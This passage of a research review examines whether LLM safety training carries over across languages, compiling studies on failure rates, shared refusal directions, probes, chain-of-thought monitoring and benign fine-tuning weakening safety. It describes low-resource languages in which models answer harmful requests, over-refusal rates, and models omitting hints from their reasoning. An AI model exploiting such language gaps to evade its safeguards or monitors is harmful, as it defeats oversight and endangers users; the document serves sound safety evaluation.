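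*DEPART* (2026) uses partial pooling to analyse 7 models on about 18 benchmarks in 54 languages, because separate estimates for each of the hundreds of pairs, such as one model with one language, would be unstable. Each combination of model, benchmark and language has only one score, so the analysis can't distinguish a real effect specific to that combination from noise. Safety testers who run one small test per language have the same problem, and they need repeated measurements or a good estimate of the noise to solve it.

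Partial pooling reduces the overall error across languages by pulling each estimate towards the average. But this makes a language with few prompts and a high true failure rate look safer than it is, which hides the languages a tester may be looking for.

For an untested language, w is zero, so the estimate is the average. Testers can improve on this by using the average of similar languages, provided they have tested some. They can check how well this works by leaving out a result they have and predicting it from the rest. *DEPART* does this one language at a time to decide whether additions to its statistical model improve the predictions. But when only one language is left out, its closest relatives are usually still in the data. Leaving out a whole stratum is a harder check, and closer to the case where testers have no results for any language of that kind.

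The Apertus results show the difference. Five of the 59 languages are native to sub-Saharan Africa. The next table gives two predictions for each of the five, one from the average of the other four and one from the average of the 54 languages outside the group. Partial pooling would pull the first set of predictions somewhat towards the overall average.

| Language | Measured failure rate (%) | Predicted from the other four (%) | Predicted from the 54 others (%) |
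|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 3.7 | 11.0 | 1.6 |
| Hausa | 11.1 | 9.2 | 1.6 |
| Swahili | 8.4 | 9.8 | 1.6 |
| Yoruba | 15.5 | 8.1 | 1.6 |
| Zulu | 9.0 | 9.7 | 1.6 |

The average error is 3.8 points when one language is missing and 7.9 points when the whole group is missing. Region is a crude way to form a stratum, and Amharic, which has its own script, fits badly with the other four. Grouping languages by the amount of training text might work better. Still, grouping by region cuts the error by about half, but only because testers had covered several languages in the group.

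A tester with data from only the ten well-resourced languages would not notice this. Predicting each one's result from the other nine gives an average error of only 0.3 points, but using the average of all ten to predict the remaining 49 languages gives an average error of 2.1 points, about seven times as much.

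## Evidence that safety training carries over to other languages

Results in ten well-resourced languages poorly predicted results in the other 49. Testers might still be able to extrapolate if they knew what makes the model refuse a request.

### The argument from mechanism

A model converts a prompt into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer before it writes a reply. The argument from mechanism goes like this:

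1. In the tested languages, refusal runs through one internal representation (a pattern of activations) that these languages share.
2. Harmful requests in the untested languages activate the same representation.
3. The results in the tested languages therefore show how the model behaves in the untested ones.

The second premise is harder to establish. A model has to recognize a request as harmful before it can refuse, and recognition may fail in one language even if all languages share the refusal step. A refusal in one language would then show that the shared step works, but not that the model recognizes harmful requests in other languages.

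Researchers have tested the argument in two ways. Some train a model to be safe in certain languages and measure whether it becomes safer in languages left out of that training. Others compare a model's activations across languages. Nearly all of this work uses open models with at most 70 billion parameters, because outsiders can't freely retrain closed models such as Claude or see their activations.

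### Less toxic text in 17 languages

Li, Yong and Bach (2024) reported an early success in reducing toxic text across languages in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*. They used preference training, which shows a model pairs of texts and makes it more likely to produce the better one. All 24,576 pairs were in English. They then gave the models the beginnings of toxic texts in 17 languages and collected 25 continuations of each. The share of prompts for which the small model mGPT produced at least one toxic continuation fell from 46.8 percent before training to 3.9 percent after.

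The rate also fell in larger models, though less steeply, from 64.2 to 20.1 percent in Llama 3 8B and from 56.8 to 23.2 percent in Aya-23 8B. The drop was probably smaller because the researchers adjusted less than 2 percent of the trainable parameters in those models. They also found individual neurons that both responded to toxic prompts and promoted toxic words in many languages, and training in English had suppressed these neurons. In mGPT, toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean and Czech, and training generally carried over better to languages in which the model could match sentences with their English translations.

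Refusing a harmful request is a different task from avoiding offensive language. A model that writes insults in Korean must already have some internal representation of them, which training can suppress. But a polite question about poisoning a neighbour, and a harmful answer to it, may contain no offensive words. Li and colleagues note that earlier studies had found little transfer for malicious instructions.

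### A refusal direction in 14 languages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, looked at refusal itself. They translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 languages and computed a refusal direction for each language:

refusal direction = average activations for harmful prompts − average activations for harmless prompts

The researchers compared directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The similarity was high across languages at the layer where refusal was easiest to detect. The directions also affect behavior. Strengthening the English direction in Gemma 2 9B lowered the failure rate to zero in most of the languages, but only from 58 to 28 percent in Yoruba. The German and Thai directions worked about as well as the English one.

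A model can use a shared direction across languages and still be less safe in some than in others. Llama 3.1 8B failed on 2.3 percent of the prompts in French, 25.0 percent in Japanese and 29.2 percent in Korean. Wang and colleagues suggest that outside English the model often fails to separate harmful prompts clearly from harmless ones. They measured this separation with the silhouette score, which is close to 1 if the two kinds of prompt form tight clusters that are far apart and close to 0 if the clusters overlap.

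| Llama 3.1 8B | English | German | Thai | Chinese | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate (%) | 1.9 | 3.5 | 10.0 | 11.9 | 82.9 |
| Silhouette score | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.32 |

The separation score explains little about failure rates in languages other than English. English has the clearest separation, but Yoruba has the second-highest score and by far the highest failure rate.

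The researchers' choice of prompts also limits the finding. Before computing a language's direction, they removed the harmful prompts that the model wasn't inclined to refuse. The result therefore shows that refusals look alike inside the model across languages, but not how often the model refuses in each one. Wang and colleagues warn that the finding may not extend to languages with extremely little data. Ivanova, who repeated the work in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, concludes that universality is a matter of degree.

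### Translated and localized prompts in 60 languages

If refusal depended only on a shared concept of harm, a model that is safe in English should be about as safe in other languages. Neuwinger and colleagues provide the broadest test of this. They adapted 200 prompts into 60 languages and 500 more from a second collection, WildGuard, into 44. WildGuard prompts often hide the request inside an elaborate framing. For the localized versions, a language model listed local groups, organizations and events on a "cultural card" for each language, and the researchers filled the gaps in the prompts with these names. The table shows the failure rates in percent.

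| Model | First set: English | Translated | Localized | WildGuard: English | Translated | Localized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5 | 4.2 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0 | 13.7 | 11.9 | 2.8 | 10.7 | 10.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 6.7 | 5.6 | 4.5 |
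| Apertus-8B | 8.5 | 10.1 | 12.2 | 4.3 | 10.5 | 8.7 |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5 | 13.0 | 6.0 | 3.2 | 14.2 | 9.3 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 0.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 2.8 | 2.4 |

Qwen and GPT-OSS behave as the argument from mechanism predicts. Olmo and the Apertus models do not, although English safety training presumably gave them some kind of refusal mechanism too. Gemma does worse in English on the first set but better on WildGuard, so even the direction of the gap can depend on the prompts.

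Localized prompts caused fewer failures than translated ones in most models, and the failures were different. When the researchers changed only the names in a prompt, local and generic terms led to failures about equally often. But of the harmful requests that succeeded with at least one kind of term, only 40 to 45 percent succeeded with both. Whether a model refuses seems to depend partly on what it has learned about particular groups and events, which a shared refusal mechanism can't supply.

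### Gains in languages absent from the training

Neuwinger and colleagues also used their data to train models to refuse harmful prompts and answer harmless ones in 44 languages, then added preference training on the models' own answers. This training left out 16 of the 60 test languages. The next table gives average failure rates, in percent, on translated prompts, excluding English.

| Model | 43 trained languages, before | After | 16 other languages, before | After |
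|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.2 | 1.1 | 11.0 | 2.3 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 24.3 | 2.8 | 15.1 | 3.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 | 2.0 | 16.0 | 2.1 |

The failure rate fell in all 16 languages for all three models. This is the best evidence so far that refusal training carries over to other languages.

Several of the 16 have close relatives among the trained languages. Bosnian, for example, is nearly the same as Croatian and Serbian. The results for Apertus suggest that this mattered little:

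| Languages | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with a close relative in training (Belarusian, Bosnian, Catalan, Galician, Icelandic, Luxembourgish, Maltese, Nepali, Urdu) | 10.3 | 1.4 |
| Untrained, without one (Armenian, Basque, Georgian, Irish, Welsh) | 11.9 | 1.4 |
| Hausa (untrained) | 11.1 | 6.9 |
| Zulu (untrained) | 12.4 | 9.7 |
| Amharic, Swahili and Yoruba (trained) | 24.1 | 1.3 |

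The training carried over to Basque, which has no known relatives, but barely to Zulu, even though the training data included Swahili, another Bantu language. The amount of text doesn't obviously explain the difference either, since Irish and Zulu are both in class 2 of the six-class scheme. Apertus could learn to refuse in African languages, because it did so in the three it was trained on. Someone who had tested only the other 14 untrained languages would have expected a failure rate of about 1.4 percent in Zulu, a seventh of the true figure.

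A more surprising exception was Olmo's failure rate in Amharic, which rose from 5.8 to 23.1 percent even though Amharic was in its training data. Perhaps Olmo had previously understood or written Amharic too poorly to give harmful help, and the training improved its Amharic more than its safety.

Olmo's over-refusal outside English rose from 2.7 to 19.8 percent, so part of its gain probably came from refusing more requests of all kinds. Apertus's average over-refusal fell from 10.3 to 6.3 percent, but in Basque and Irish it rose from about 3.5 to 12 percent.

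The three models had also been through their developers' own safety training, perhaps in some of the 16 languages. But the researchers got similar results when they started from a version of Apertus without that training. That version ended with an average failure rate of 1.5 percent outside English. Even if all of those failures were in the 16 untrained languages, the average there would be only about 5.5 percent.

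The experiment shows what training in 44 languages does for a 45th. It can't show whether English alone would have been enough.

### English-only training and other European languages

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, tested this with RefusEU, a dataset of harmful prompts in 12 European languages, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. They started from two Llama models in which other people had disabled refusals, so that any new refusals would come mostly from their own training. They used preference training with different sets of languages and tested each model on 1,400 prompts per language. The table gives average failure rates in percent. The better-resourced group is English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese, and the other group is Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

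| Training languages | Llama 8B, better-resourced | Llama 8B, others | Llama 70B, better-resourced | Llama 70B, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8 | 59.0 | 67.2 | 68.7 |
| English | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 9.1 |
| Six better-resourced | 2.6 | 3.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 |
| All but English | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| All 12 | 1.1 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

English safety training cut the larger model's failure rate on Slovenian prompts from 73.3 percent to 19.8 percent, so much of the training carried over. But the model still failed far more often in Slovenian and Slovak (13.5 percent) than in English (0.05 percent), even though both are official languages of the European Union and have far more text than most of the world's languages.

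Dataset size may explain some of the gap, since the English set had 2,889 examples and the full set had twelve times as many.

The smaller model doesn't fit the headline result, because English-only training made it safer on average than training in all 12 languages did. But English-only training also made it much less likely to answer in the language of the prompt, with drops of nearly 40 percent in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. A refusal in the wrong language counts as safe in the failure rate, though it is less useful to a Slovak speaker. If the model was switching to English, its results are weak evidence of how well it refuses in Slovak.

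The researchers also trained the smaller model on one language at a time, with equal amounts of data. They report that training carries over better between related languages, but training in English did better still. In Latvian, the failure rate was 13.8 percent after training in Lithuanian, its closest relative in the set, and 6.2 percent after training in English. In Portuguese, it was 1.9 percent after Spanish and 0.4 percent after English. Training in Latvian carried over to English much less well, leaving a failure rate of 35 percent. How well training carries over therefore depends on both the training language and the target language, which we would not expect from a shared mechanism alone.

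Training on RefusEU can reduce safety failures in non-European languages. Neuwinger and colleagues tested a public version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on RefusEU on the MultiJail benchmark. Its failure rate in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese was 0.0 percent, compared with 4.3 percent for the original model. Some of this apparent transfer may come from the model learning to refuse too readily, because RefusEU contains only prompts that call for a refusal.

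The review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) also reports mixed results. Safety learned in well-resourced languages often weakens in other languages, but training in a carefully chosen subset of languages can carry over broadly.

### Safety pathways shared with English

Earlier in 2026, *Who Transfers Safety?* identified individual neurons that support refusal in several languages. In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) extended this work to pathways, which are links between neurons in neighbouring layers. They counted a link as a safety pathway if the two neurons tended to be active together on harmful prompts but not on harmless ones, or if changing the first neuron changed the second. They mapped these pathways in English and nine other languages, including Thai, Swahili and Nepali, and looked for the ones each language shares with English.

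In both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, languages that shared more pathways with English had lower failure rates. Pathway sharing is therefore more informative about failure rates than the refusal direction, which was similar in languages with very different failure rates. It also measures how much of the mechanism is shared, rather than only whether it is shared.

The pathways seem to affect refusal. Disrupting the shared ones in Qwen raised the failure rate outside English from 32.5 to 91.7 percent on one benchmark, while disrupting the same number of random ones barely changed it. Oddly, disrupting all of a language's safety pathways, including the shared ones, raised the rate to only 82.7 percent. The pathways must interact in some way the map doesn't show.

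Miao and colleagues then trained models by adjusting only the parameters tied to English safety pathways, less than 1 percent of the total. In another test, with Gemma 2 9B, they left one language at a time out of the training data. Across five languages left out this way, the average failure rate on MultiJail fell from 10.1 to 3.9 percent. The rate fell from 13.7 to 2.9 percent in Nepali, but only from 13.0 to 7.3 percent in Bengali.

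It is less clear that the pathways were responsible for the gains. In Llama, targeted training cut the MultiJail failure rate from 31.9 to 5.0 percent, but training an equal number of random pathways on the same data cut it to 9.0 percent. The data would therefore have produced most of the improvement without targeting. In Qwen, however, training the targeted pathways helped a great deal, while training random ones hardly helped.

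### The extrapolator's circle

To map the pathways in a language, Miao and colleagues needed 802 harmful prompts with refusals and 1,000 harmless prompts with answers in that language. A tester with that data could test the model in that language directly.

In *Across the Boundaries* (2008), the philosopher Daniel Steel describes a general problem with extrapolation, which he calls the extrapolator's circle. People extrapolate from one population to another when they can't study the second one properly. To justify this, they need to know that the same mechanism works in both. But finding that out seems to require the study of the second population that they were trying to avoid.

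Wang and colleagues found a universal refusal direction across "safety-aligned" languages, meaning languages in which the model refuses reliably. To find out whether Hausa is one of them, a tester has to measure how often the model refuses in Hausa, which is the measurement the argument from mechanism was supposed to make unnecessary.

Steel's solution is to compare only the steps where a difference is likely. Trott retells Steel's main example in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*. Aflatoxins, poisons made by moulds, cause cancer in rats but apparently not in mice. Researchers could not ethically feed them to people to see which animal humans resemble, so they compared how the three species break the poison down. The first phase was similar in all three. In the second, mice detoxified the poison very effectively, while rats and humans did not. Human cells in the laboratory also developed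 the same kind of mutation as living rats. Researchers could therefore conclude that rats were the better model without tracing the whole process in humans.

Before a model can refuse a harmful request, it has to split the text into tokens, understand the request and recognize the harm. The refusal step looks alike across many languages, so someone testing a new language could similarly check only whether the model recognizes harm in it.

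Other philosophers and medical researchers are more cautious. Howick and Aronson point out that mechanisms are often incompletely understood and sometimes behave paradoxically, as Olmo did in Amharic. They conclude that knowledge of mechanisms can reduce the problem of extrapolation but never fully solve it. In *Assessing the role of evidence of mechanisms in causal extrapolation*, Pérez-González and Iranzo (2021) argue that such evidence is highly questionable as support for an extrapolation but can be reliable as a reason against one. For languages, this would mean that a missing mechanism is a serious reason to doubt that a safety result carries over, while a shared mechanism is only weak evidence that it does.

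The evidence a tester needs also depends on the claim. Khosrowi (2021) notes that some extrapolations are much harder than others. The 48 cases out of 48 support well the modest claim that training in 44 languages will lower the failure rate in a 45th. Predicting that the rate in the 45th will be about 2 percent is far more demanding, and for Apertus that prediction would have been badly wrong in Zulu.

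### Internal probes as a partial check

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. Researchers train it to tell harmful from harmless prompts in English and then apply it to another language. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026), this took one pass through the model per prompt on a single GPU, with no answers to generate or grade. When the harmless prompts closely resembled the harmful ones, the model's representations of harm got worse from one resource tier to the next. Easier prompts hid this decline. Wang and colleagues took their harmless prompts from a collection of ordinary instructions, so their results may overstate how well the model separates harmful from harmless prompts.

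A probe's cut-off also needs adjusting. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), a cut-off that worked on one set of prompts did not work on another, and the probes flagged 29 to 42 percent of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. To set the cut-off for a new language, a tester needs labelled prompts in that language, so probes only partly remove the need for data in untested languages.

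Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, examined Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They computed the difference between harmful and harmless prompts in each language and asked how much of the English refusal direction it contained:

retained share = (English direction · other language's difference) ÷ (English direction · English direction) × 100

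The dot stands for the dot product, which is large when two vectors are long and point the same way. A share of 100 percent means the English signal is fully present, and a negative share means the difference points partly the opposite way. Across three models and four languages, the share for translated prompts was below 10 percent in 11 of the 12 cases, including six where it was negative. In the remaining case, Swahili in Llama, it was 27 percent. However, these figures come from layer 16, and Wang and colleagues found the greatest similarity in Llama 3.1 8B around layer 12, so another layer might have given higher shares.

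Oppong and colleagues deliberately looked at activations instead of answers, so their results don't show whether the models actually fail more often where the share is low. The failure rates that Neuwinger and colleagues measured for Llama 3.1 8B allow a rough comparison:

| Language | Retained share in Llama (%) | Failure rate of Llama 3.1 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 27.3 | 16.8 |
| Hausa | −1.6 | 8.7 |
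| Amharic | −7.4 | 15.3 |

Swahili has far more of the English signal than the other two languages, but it also has the highest failure rate. The two teams used different prompts and perhaps different versions of Llama, and the failure rate in Hausa may be low partly because some answers didn't address the prompt. Three languages are too few to show whether this measure tracks safety, but they give no sign that it does. A poor result on a probe is a good reason to test a language, but it doesn't prove that the model is unsafe in that language.

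A probe also saves less work than it seems to, because it still needs translated prompts and someone fluent to check them. Once testers have those, collecting the model's answers takes little extra work. A probe mainly saves the grading, so it is most useful in languages where testers can find someone to translate a few hundred prompts but have no judge they can trust to grade thousands of answers.

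## Languages in which safety behavior breaks down

Several research teams have found models that refuse harmful requests in English but answer most of them in another language. A large rise in a model's failure rate in one language counts as a breakdown only if bad translation, judge errors and incoherent answers do not explain it. A breakdown in one language is enough to refute the claim that a model is safe in every language.

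Many studies count every answer that isn't a refusal as a failure, which can make a breakdown look larger than it is. If a mistranslation made the prompt harmless, the model was right to answer it. If the model replied with repeated words or in the wrong language, its answer didn't help anyone. *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compared automatic judges with human ratings of 1,361 answers, on a scale from 0 (no harmful help) to 1 (full harmful help). A judge that only searched for refusal phrases rated the answers 0.48 too high on average.

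### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Ivanova found the largest rises when she tested the open model Qwen2.5-14B. She machine-translated harmful and harmless prompts into Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, and used English and Yoruba for comparison. She measured how well the model's activations separate harmful from harmless prompts using the silhouette score, which is close to 0 if the activations for the two kinds of prompt overlap. She then strengthened the English refusal direction in the three new languages.

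| Language | Failure rate (%) | Silhouette score | Failure rate with the English direction strengthened (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9 | 0.356 | – |
| Belarusian | 24.7 | 0.169 | 1 |
| Yoruba | 61.5 | 0.085 | – |
| Bashkir | 87.9 | 0.046 | 41 |
| Tajik | 92.0 | 0.065 | 43 |

Failure rates rise as the separation gets worse, except that the order of Bashkir and Tajik is reversed. This pattern may not hold for other models, since Wang and colleagues didn't find it outside English in Llama.

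Strengthening the direction removed nearly all the failures in Belarusian and about half of those in Bashkir and Tajik, so the model can refuse in all three languages. But the same change can also make a model refuse harmless requests, so it doesn't show that the model detects harm in Bashkir or Tajik. Ivanova took the direction from layer 30. The Bashkir direction was most similar to the English one at around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction was most similar to it at around layers 20 to 25. Measurements at layer 30 may therefore miss some of what the model detects in these languages.

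Bad translation is unlikely to explain the Tajik result. Ivanova has a background in Farsi, which is close enough to Tajik for her to check the prompts, and translation errors could explain the result only if they had made most of the prompts harmless. Her check was weakest in Bashkir, where she relied on Turkish and on Russian loanwords.

Incoherent answers are harder to rule out, because Ivanova counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as a failure and doesn't report whether the answers made sense. For Belarusian, her failure rate is 24.7 percent, but she also reports a successful attack rate of 16 percent. If the same ratio held in Tajik, the failure rate there would still be about 60 percent, rather than 92. The ratio could well be lower, since the model probably writes worse Tajik than Belarusian. The true Tajik rate is probably below 92 percent but is likely still many times the English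 rate. These results all come from a single model.

### Models that register harm but don't refuse

In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in 23 languages, which they sorted into tiers by share of Common Crawl. On average, the models refused 87.9 percent of the harmful prompts in the ten high-resource languages, 78.9 percent in the seven medium-resource ones and 43.9 percent in the six low-resource ones.

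The researchers checked their judge on 600 responses, and people agreed with 92.5 percent of its labels. Its most common error was labeling an answer as a refusal, so the true refusal rates are probably a little lower. The table shows the percentage of harmful and harmless prompts that each model refused in the low-resource languages.

| Language | Qwen2.5-7B: harmful | Harmless | Gemma 2 9B: harmful | Harmless | Llama 3.1 8B: harmful | Harmless |
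|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 22.9 | 9.0 | 86.2 | 1.0 | 38.6 | 0.8 |
| Amharic | 4.4 | 5.4 | 72.7 | 14.4 | 9.8 | 7.0 |
| Burmese | 29.5 | 8.4 | 54.9 | 3.8 | 40.2 | 8.0 |
| Khmer | 31.1 | 7.0 | 74.3 | 5.4 | 44.8 | 5.2 |
| Sinhala | 41.4 | 11.6 | 67.0 | 5.8 | 40.9 | 4.8 |
| Yoruba | 43.5 | 39.8 | 66.6 | 30.4 | 20.8 | 9.8 |

Aziz and colleagues call the failure selective, because the models answered harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Llama fits this description in Swahili, where it refused very few harmless requests but more than a third of the harmful ones. Qwen does not fit it in Amharic, where it refused harmless requests slightly more often than harmful ones and so showed no sign of telling them apart. In Yoruba, Qwen refused 39.8 percent of harmless requests and 43.5 percent of harmful ones. Many of those refusals may only mean that it didn't understand the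 request, in which case the figure for harmful requests overstates its safety.

A low refusal rate on harmless requests also doesn't show that the answers were useful, because a model that replied to everything with nonsense would have a low refusal rate too. In Swahili, Amharic, Sinhala and Yoruba, the three models scored between 23 and 35 percent on a multiple-choice exam where guessing gives about 25 percent. These scores suggest poor comprehension, so some of the models' answers to harmful requests were probably useless.

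To find the cause inside the models, the researchers computed a direction from harmful and harmless prompts in the ten high-resource languages and scored prompts in the other languages along it. The scores separated harmful from harmless prompts well, with an AUC above 0.85 in most languages, including some in which the model rarely refused. But harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower overall, so fewer of them reached the level at which the model refuses.

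Based on this finding, the researchers used 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples per language to set a new cut-off for each language, then strengthened the direction only for prompts above it. Refusals of harmful prompts rose from 43.9 to 67.2 percent, while refusals of harmless ones rose from 9.8 to 12.7 percent. In Qwen, about two thirds of the harmful prompts that it still answered were above the cut-off, so strengthening the direction had not been enough to make the model refuse them.

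Ivanova's low silhouette scores are compatible with the high AUC. The silhouette score is high only if harmful and harmless prompts form tight, separate clusters. The AUC depends only on how the prompts are ordered along one direction, not on other differences between them, such as topic or length. Harmful and harmless prompts can therefore be mixed together overall and still be well separated along that direction.

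The result weakens the case for extrapolating by comparing only the steps where a difference is likely, as Steel advises. A tester who checked only whether the model recognizes harm would approve languages in which it refuses fewer than a quarter of the harmful requests.

### Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili

Oppong and colleagues reach a different conclusion about what happens inside the models, reporting that harmful prompts in four African languages usually retain less than 10 percent of the English refusal signal. The signal is how far apart harmful and harmless prompts lie along the refusal direction, so the figure doesn't mean that the model refuses a tenth as often.

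Most of these figures are compatible with the high AUC that Aziz and colleagues found, because even a small difference can separate harmful from harmless prompts if it is consistent enough. The negative figures are harder to reconcile with that AUC, because they mean that harmful prompts score lower than harmless ones on average. The choice of layer may explain the discrepancy. Oppong and colleagues report Llama's activations at layer 16, while Aziz and colleagues used layer 10, where their direction had the most effect on refusals.

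Oppong and colleagues calculated how likely a model was to produce one of several stock refusal phrases, in English or the language of the prompt. They used this measure instead of failure rates because they consider automatic judges unreliable in these languages. The average probability was 1.05 percent for literally translated prompts and 1.15 percent for those adapted to the local culture. They conclude that the models fail to begin a refusal in over 98.8 percent of cases.

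That conclusion goes too far, since a model can refuse in words that aren't on the list. For Swahili, the average probability of the listed words was about 0.2 percent, but Aziz and colleagues found that models of similar size refused 23 to 86 percent of harmful Swahili prompts. The two sets of prompts differed, but a gap this large suggests that the list misses most refusals.

Native speakers who read the models' answers also noted repetition in all four languages, corrupted script in Amharic, and Bible verses that one model inserted into its Twi answers for no apparent reason. Such answers are evidence of poor language ability, not of a safety breakdown. But the readers also noted an answer in which the model Mistral gave harmful help in fluent, grammatical Swahili, so genuine safety failures do occur, though the notes don't show how often.

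### Lower failure rates in other tests

A widely cited 2023 study found that GPT-4 failed on 79 percent of harmful prompts in languages with little text. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce one of these failures, they generally got vacuous or incoherent answers.

The same problem could affect the newer results. Three teams have tested Llama 3.1 8B in some of the same languages, with very different failure rates (in percent):

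| Study | Swahili | Amharic | Yoruba | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aziz and colleagues | 61.4 | 90.2 | 79.2 | Any answer that isn't a refusal |
| Neuwinger and colleagues | 16.8 | 15.3 | – | An unsafe answer |
| Gaikwad | 10.7 | – | 9.3 | An unsafe answer |

The 70-point gap in Yoruba is too large to be due to chance. The teams used different prompts, but how they defined failure probably matters more. If every answer that isn't a refusal counts as a failure, the total includes nonsense and irrelevant replies. Gaikwad's failure rate could be too low, because the judge was a model with only about a billion parameters and no Yoruba speaker checked its labels. The true rate is probably in between, and Yoruba speakers could narrow it down by reading a few hundred answers.

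Gaikwad tested the model on 75 prompts in six languages. It gave no unsafe answers in English, but 35 of its 375 answers (9.3 percent) in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog were unsafe. If the two underlying rates were equal, a difference this large would be very unlikely (p = 0.0013). This calculation treats the 375 answers as independent, but they come from the same 75 prompts in five languages, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than it looks.

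The gap also depends heavily on the type of prompt. Outside English, the model failed on 4.4 percent of the ordinary prompts and 19.2 percent of those with background text. Failure rates differed much less among the five languages, from 6.7 percent in Tagalog to 10.7 percent in Swahili and Bengali. Gaikwad left out another 25 prompts, which asked for copyrighted text such as song lyrics. The model reproduced lyrics in English but couldn't write fluent ones in Yoruba, so it would have looked safer in Yoruba only because it was less capable.

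Commercial models have also done fairly well. In *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) gave seven of them single harmful prompts in English, Afrikaans, Swahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu, and read all the answers instead of relying on an automatic judge. Only DeepSeek failed more than 10 percent of the time in any language. Its failure rate was 17.4 percent in isiZulu and 13.0 percent in Swahili.

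Language clearly affected how often answers were irrelevant or nonsensical, but its effect on how often they were harmful was not statistically significant (p = 0.089). Marx and Dunaiski conclude that language does not determine whether an answer is harmful, but their test used only 47 prompts and could easily have missed a moderate effect, and all seven models had their lowest failure rate in English. Marx and Dunaiski also kept only the prompts that Google Translate handled best, which reduces translation errors but makes the test less like ordinary use.

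In *AIR-BENCH Live*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had perfect scores in English, Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese because a filter in front of each model blocked every harmful prompt. The scores are evidence that each product as a whole protects users in these four languages, but they don't show how the models themselves would respond or whether the filters work in Tajik. The benchmark also doesn't measure how many harmless requests the filters block.

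For the other 12 models, the average safety score was 0.03 lower across all four languages than in English alone, so the other three languages averaged about 0.04 lower than English. Three models were slightly safer overall than in English. These gaps are evidence only about well-resourced languages.

The evidence for severe breakdowns comes mainly from open models with at most 14 billion parameters, in languages with little text. Studies that found lower failure rates defined failure more strictly or tested better-resourced languages or commercial models. None of these studies tested a leading 2026 model in Bashkir or Tajik, so the lower rates don't rule out breakdowns there.

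### Monitoring a model's reasoning

Refusing harmful requests is only one part of safety. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers can monitor it for signs of bad behavior. This monitoring works only if the reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reaches its answer.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut models' reasoning short or inserted errors into it to see whether the answers changed, and found that how much the models relied on their reasoning varied by language. Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Reliance Hypothesis*, asked whether this variation depends on the amount of text in a language. They gave four small open models the same multiple-choice questions in eight languages, from English to Yoruba, and replaced a single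 word in the model's reasoning with its opposite.

On questions that mainly test knowledge, the change noticeably affected 4 percent of the answers in English and 35 percent in Yoruba. The researchers attribute this difference to recall: a model can often recall the answer in English without relying on its reasoning, but needs that reasoning in languages where it can recall less. Questions that require calculation or logic showed no such consistent trend, presumably because the model has to work out the answer in every language.

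Monitoring could therefore be more informative in languages with little text, the opposite of the usual pattern for refusals. But the share of usable outputs fell from 97 percent in English to 35 percent in Yoruba, so a monitor would often have nothing reliable to read. The experiment also used exam questions rather than attempts to hide bad behavior. A model may rely on its reasoning and still leave out something important. Resck and colleagues report that models in a 2026 study by Onyame and colleagues almost never mentioned misleading hints in their reasoning.

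### Safety changes after harmless fine-tuning

Safety behavior can also break down after testing, because companies often fine-tune models, which means training them further for a particular task or language. Earlier research showed that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety even when the new training data is harmless. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) examined whether this effect depends on the language.

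The researchers wrote 1,000 harmless examples, translated them into eight other languages and fine-tuned six small models on one language at a time. They then measured failure rates on 440 harmful prompts, both in English and in the fine-tuning language. The table shows some results, in percent, for two models with about a billion parameters.

| Model | Fine-tuning language | English prompts: before | After | Prompts in the fine-tuning language: before | After |
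|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | English | 30.2 | 65.5 | 30.2 | 65.5 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Portuguese | 30.2 | 72.0 | 17.7 | 60.3 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Hindi | 30.2 | 76.8 | 16.6 | 42.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | English | 34.5 | 38.4 | 34.5 | 38.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Portuguese | 34.5 | 49.5 | 13.2 | 25.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Hindi | 34.5 | 50.5 | 23.0 | 13.7 |

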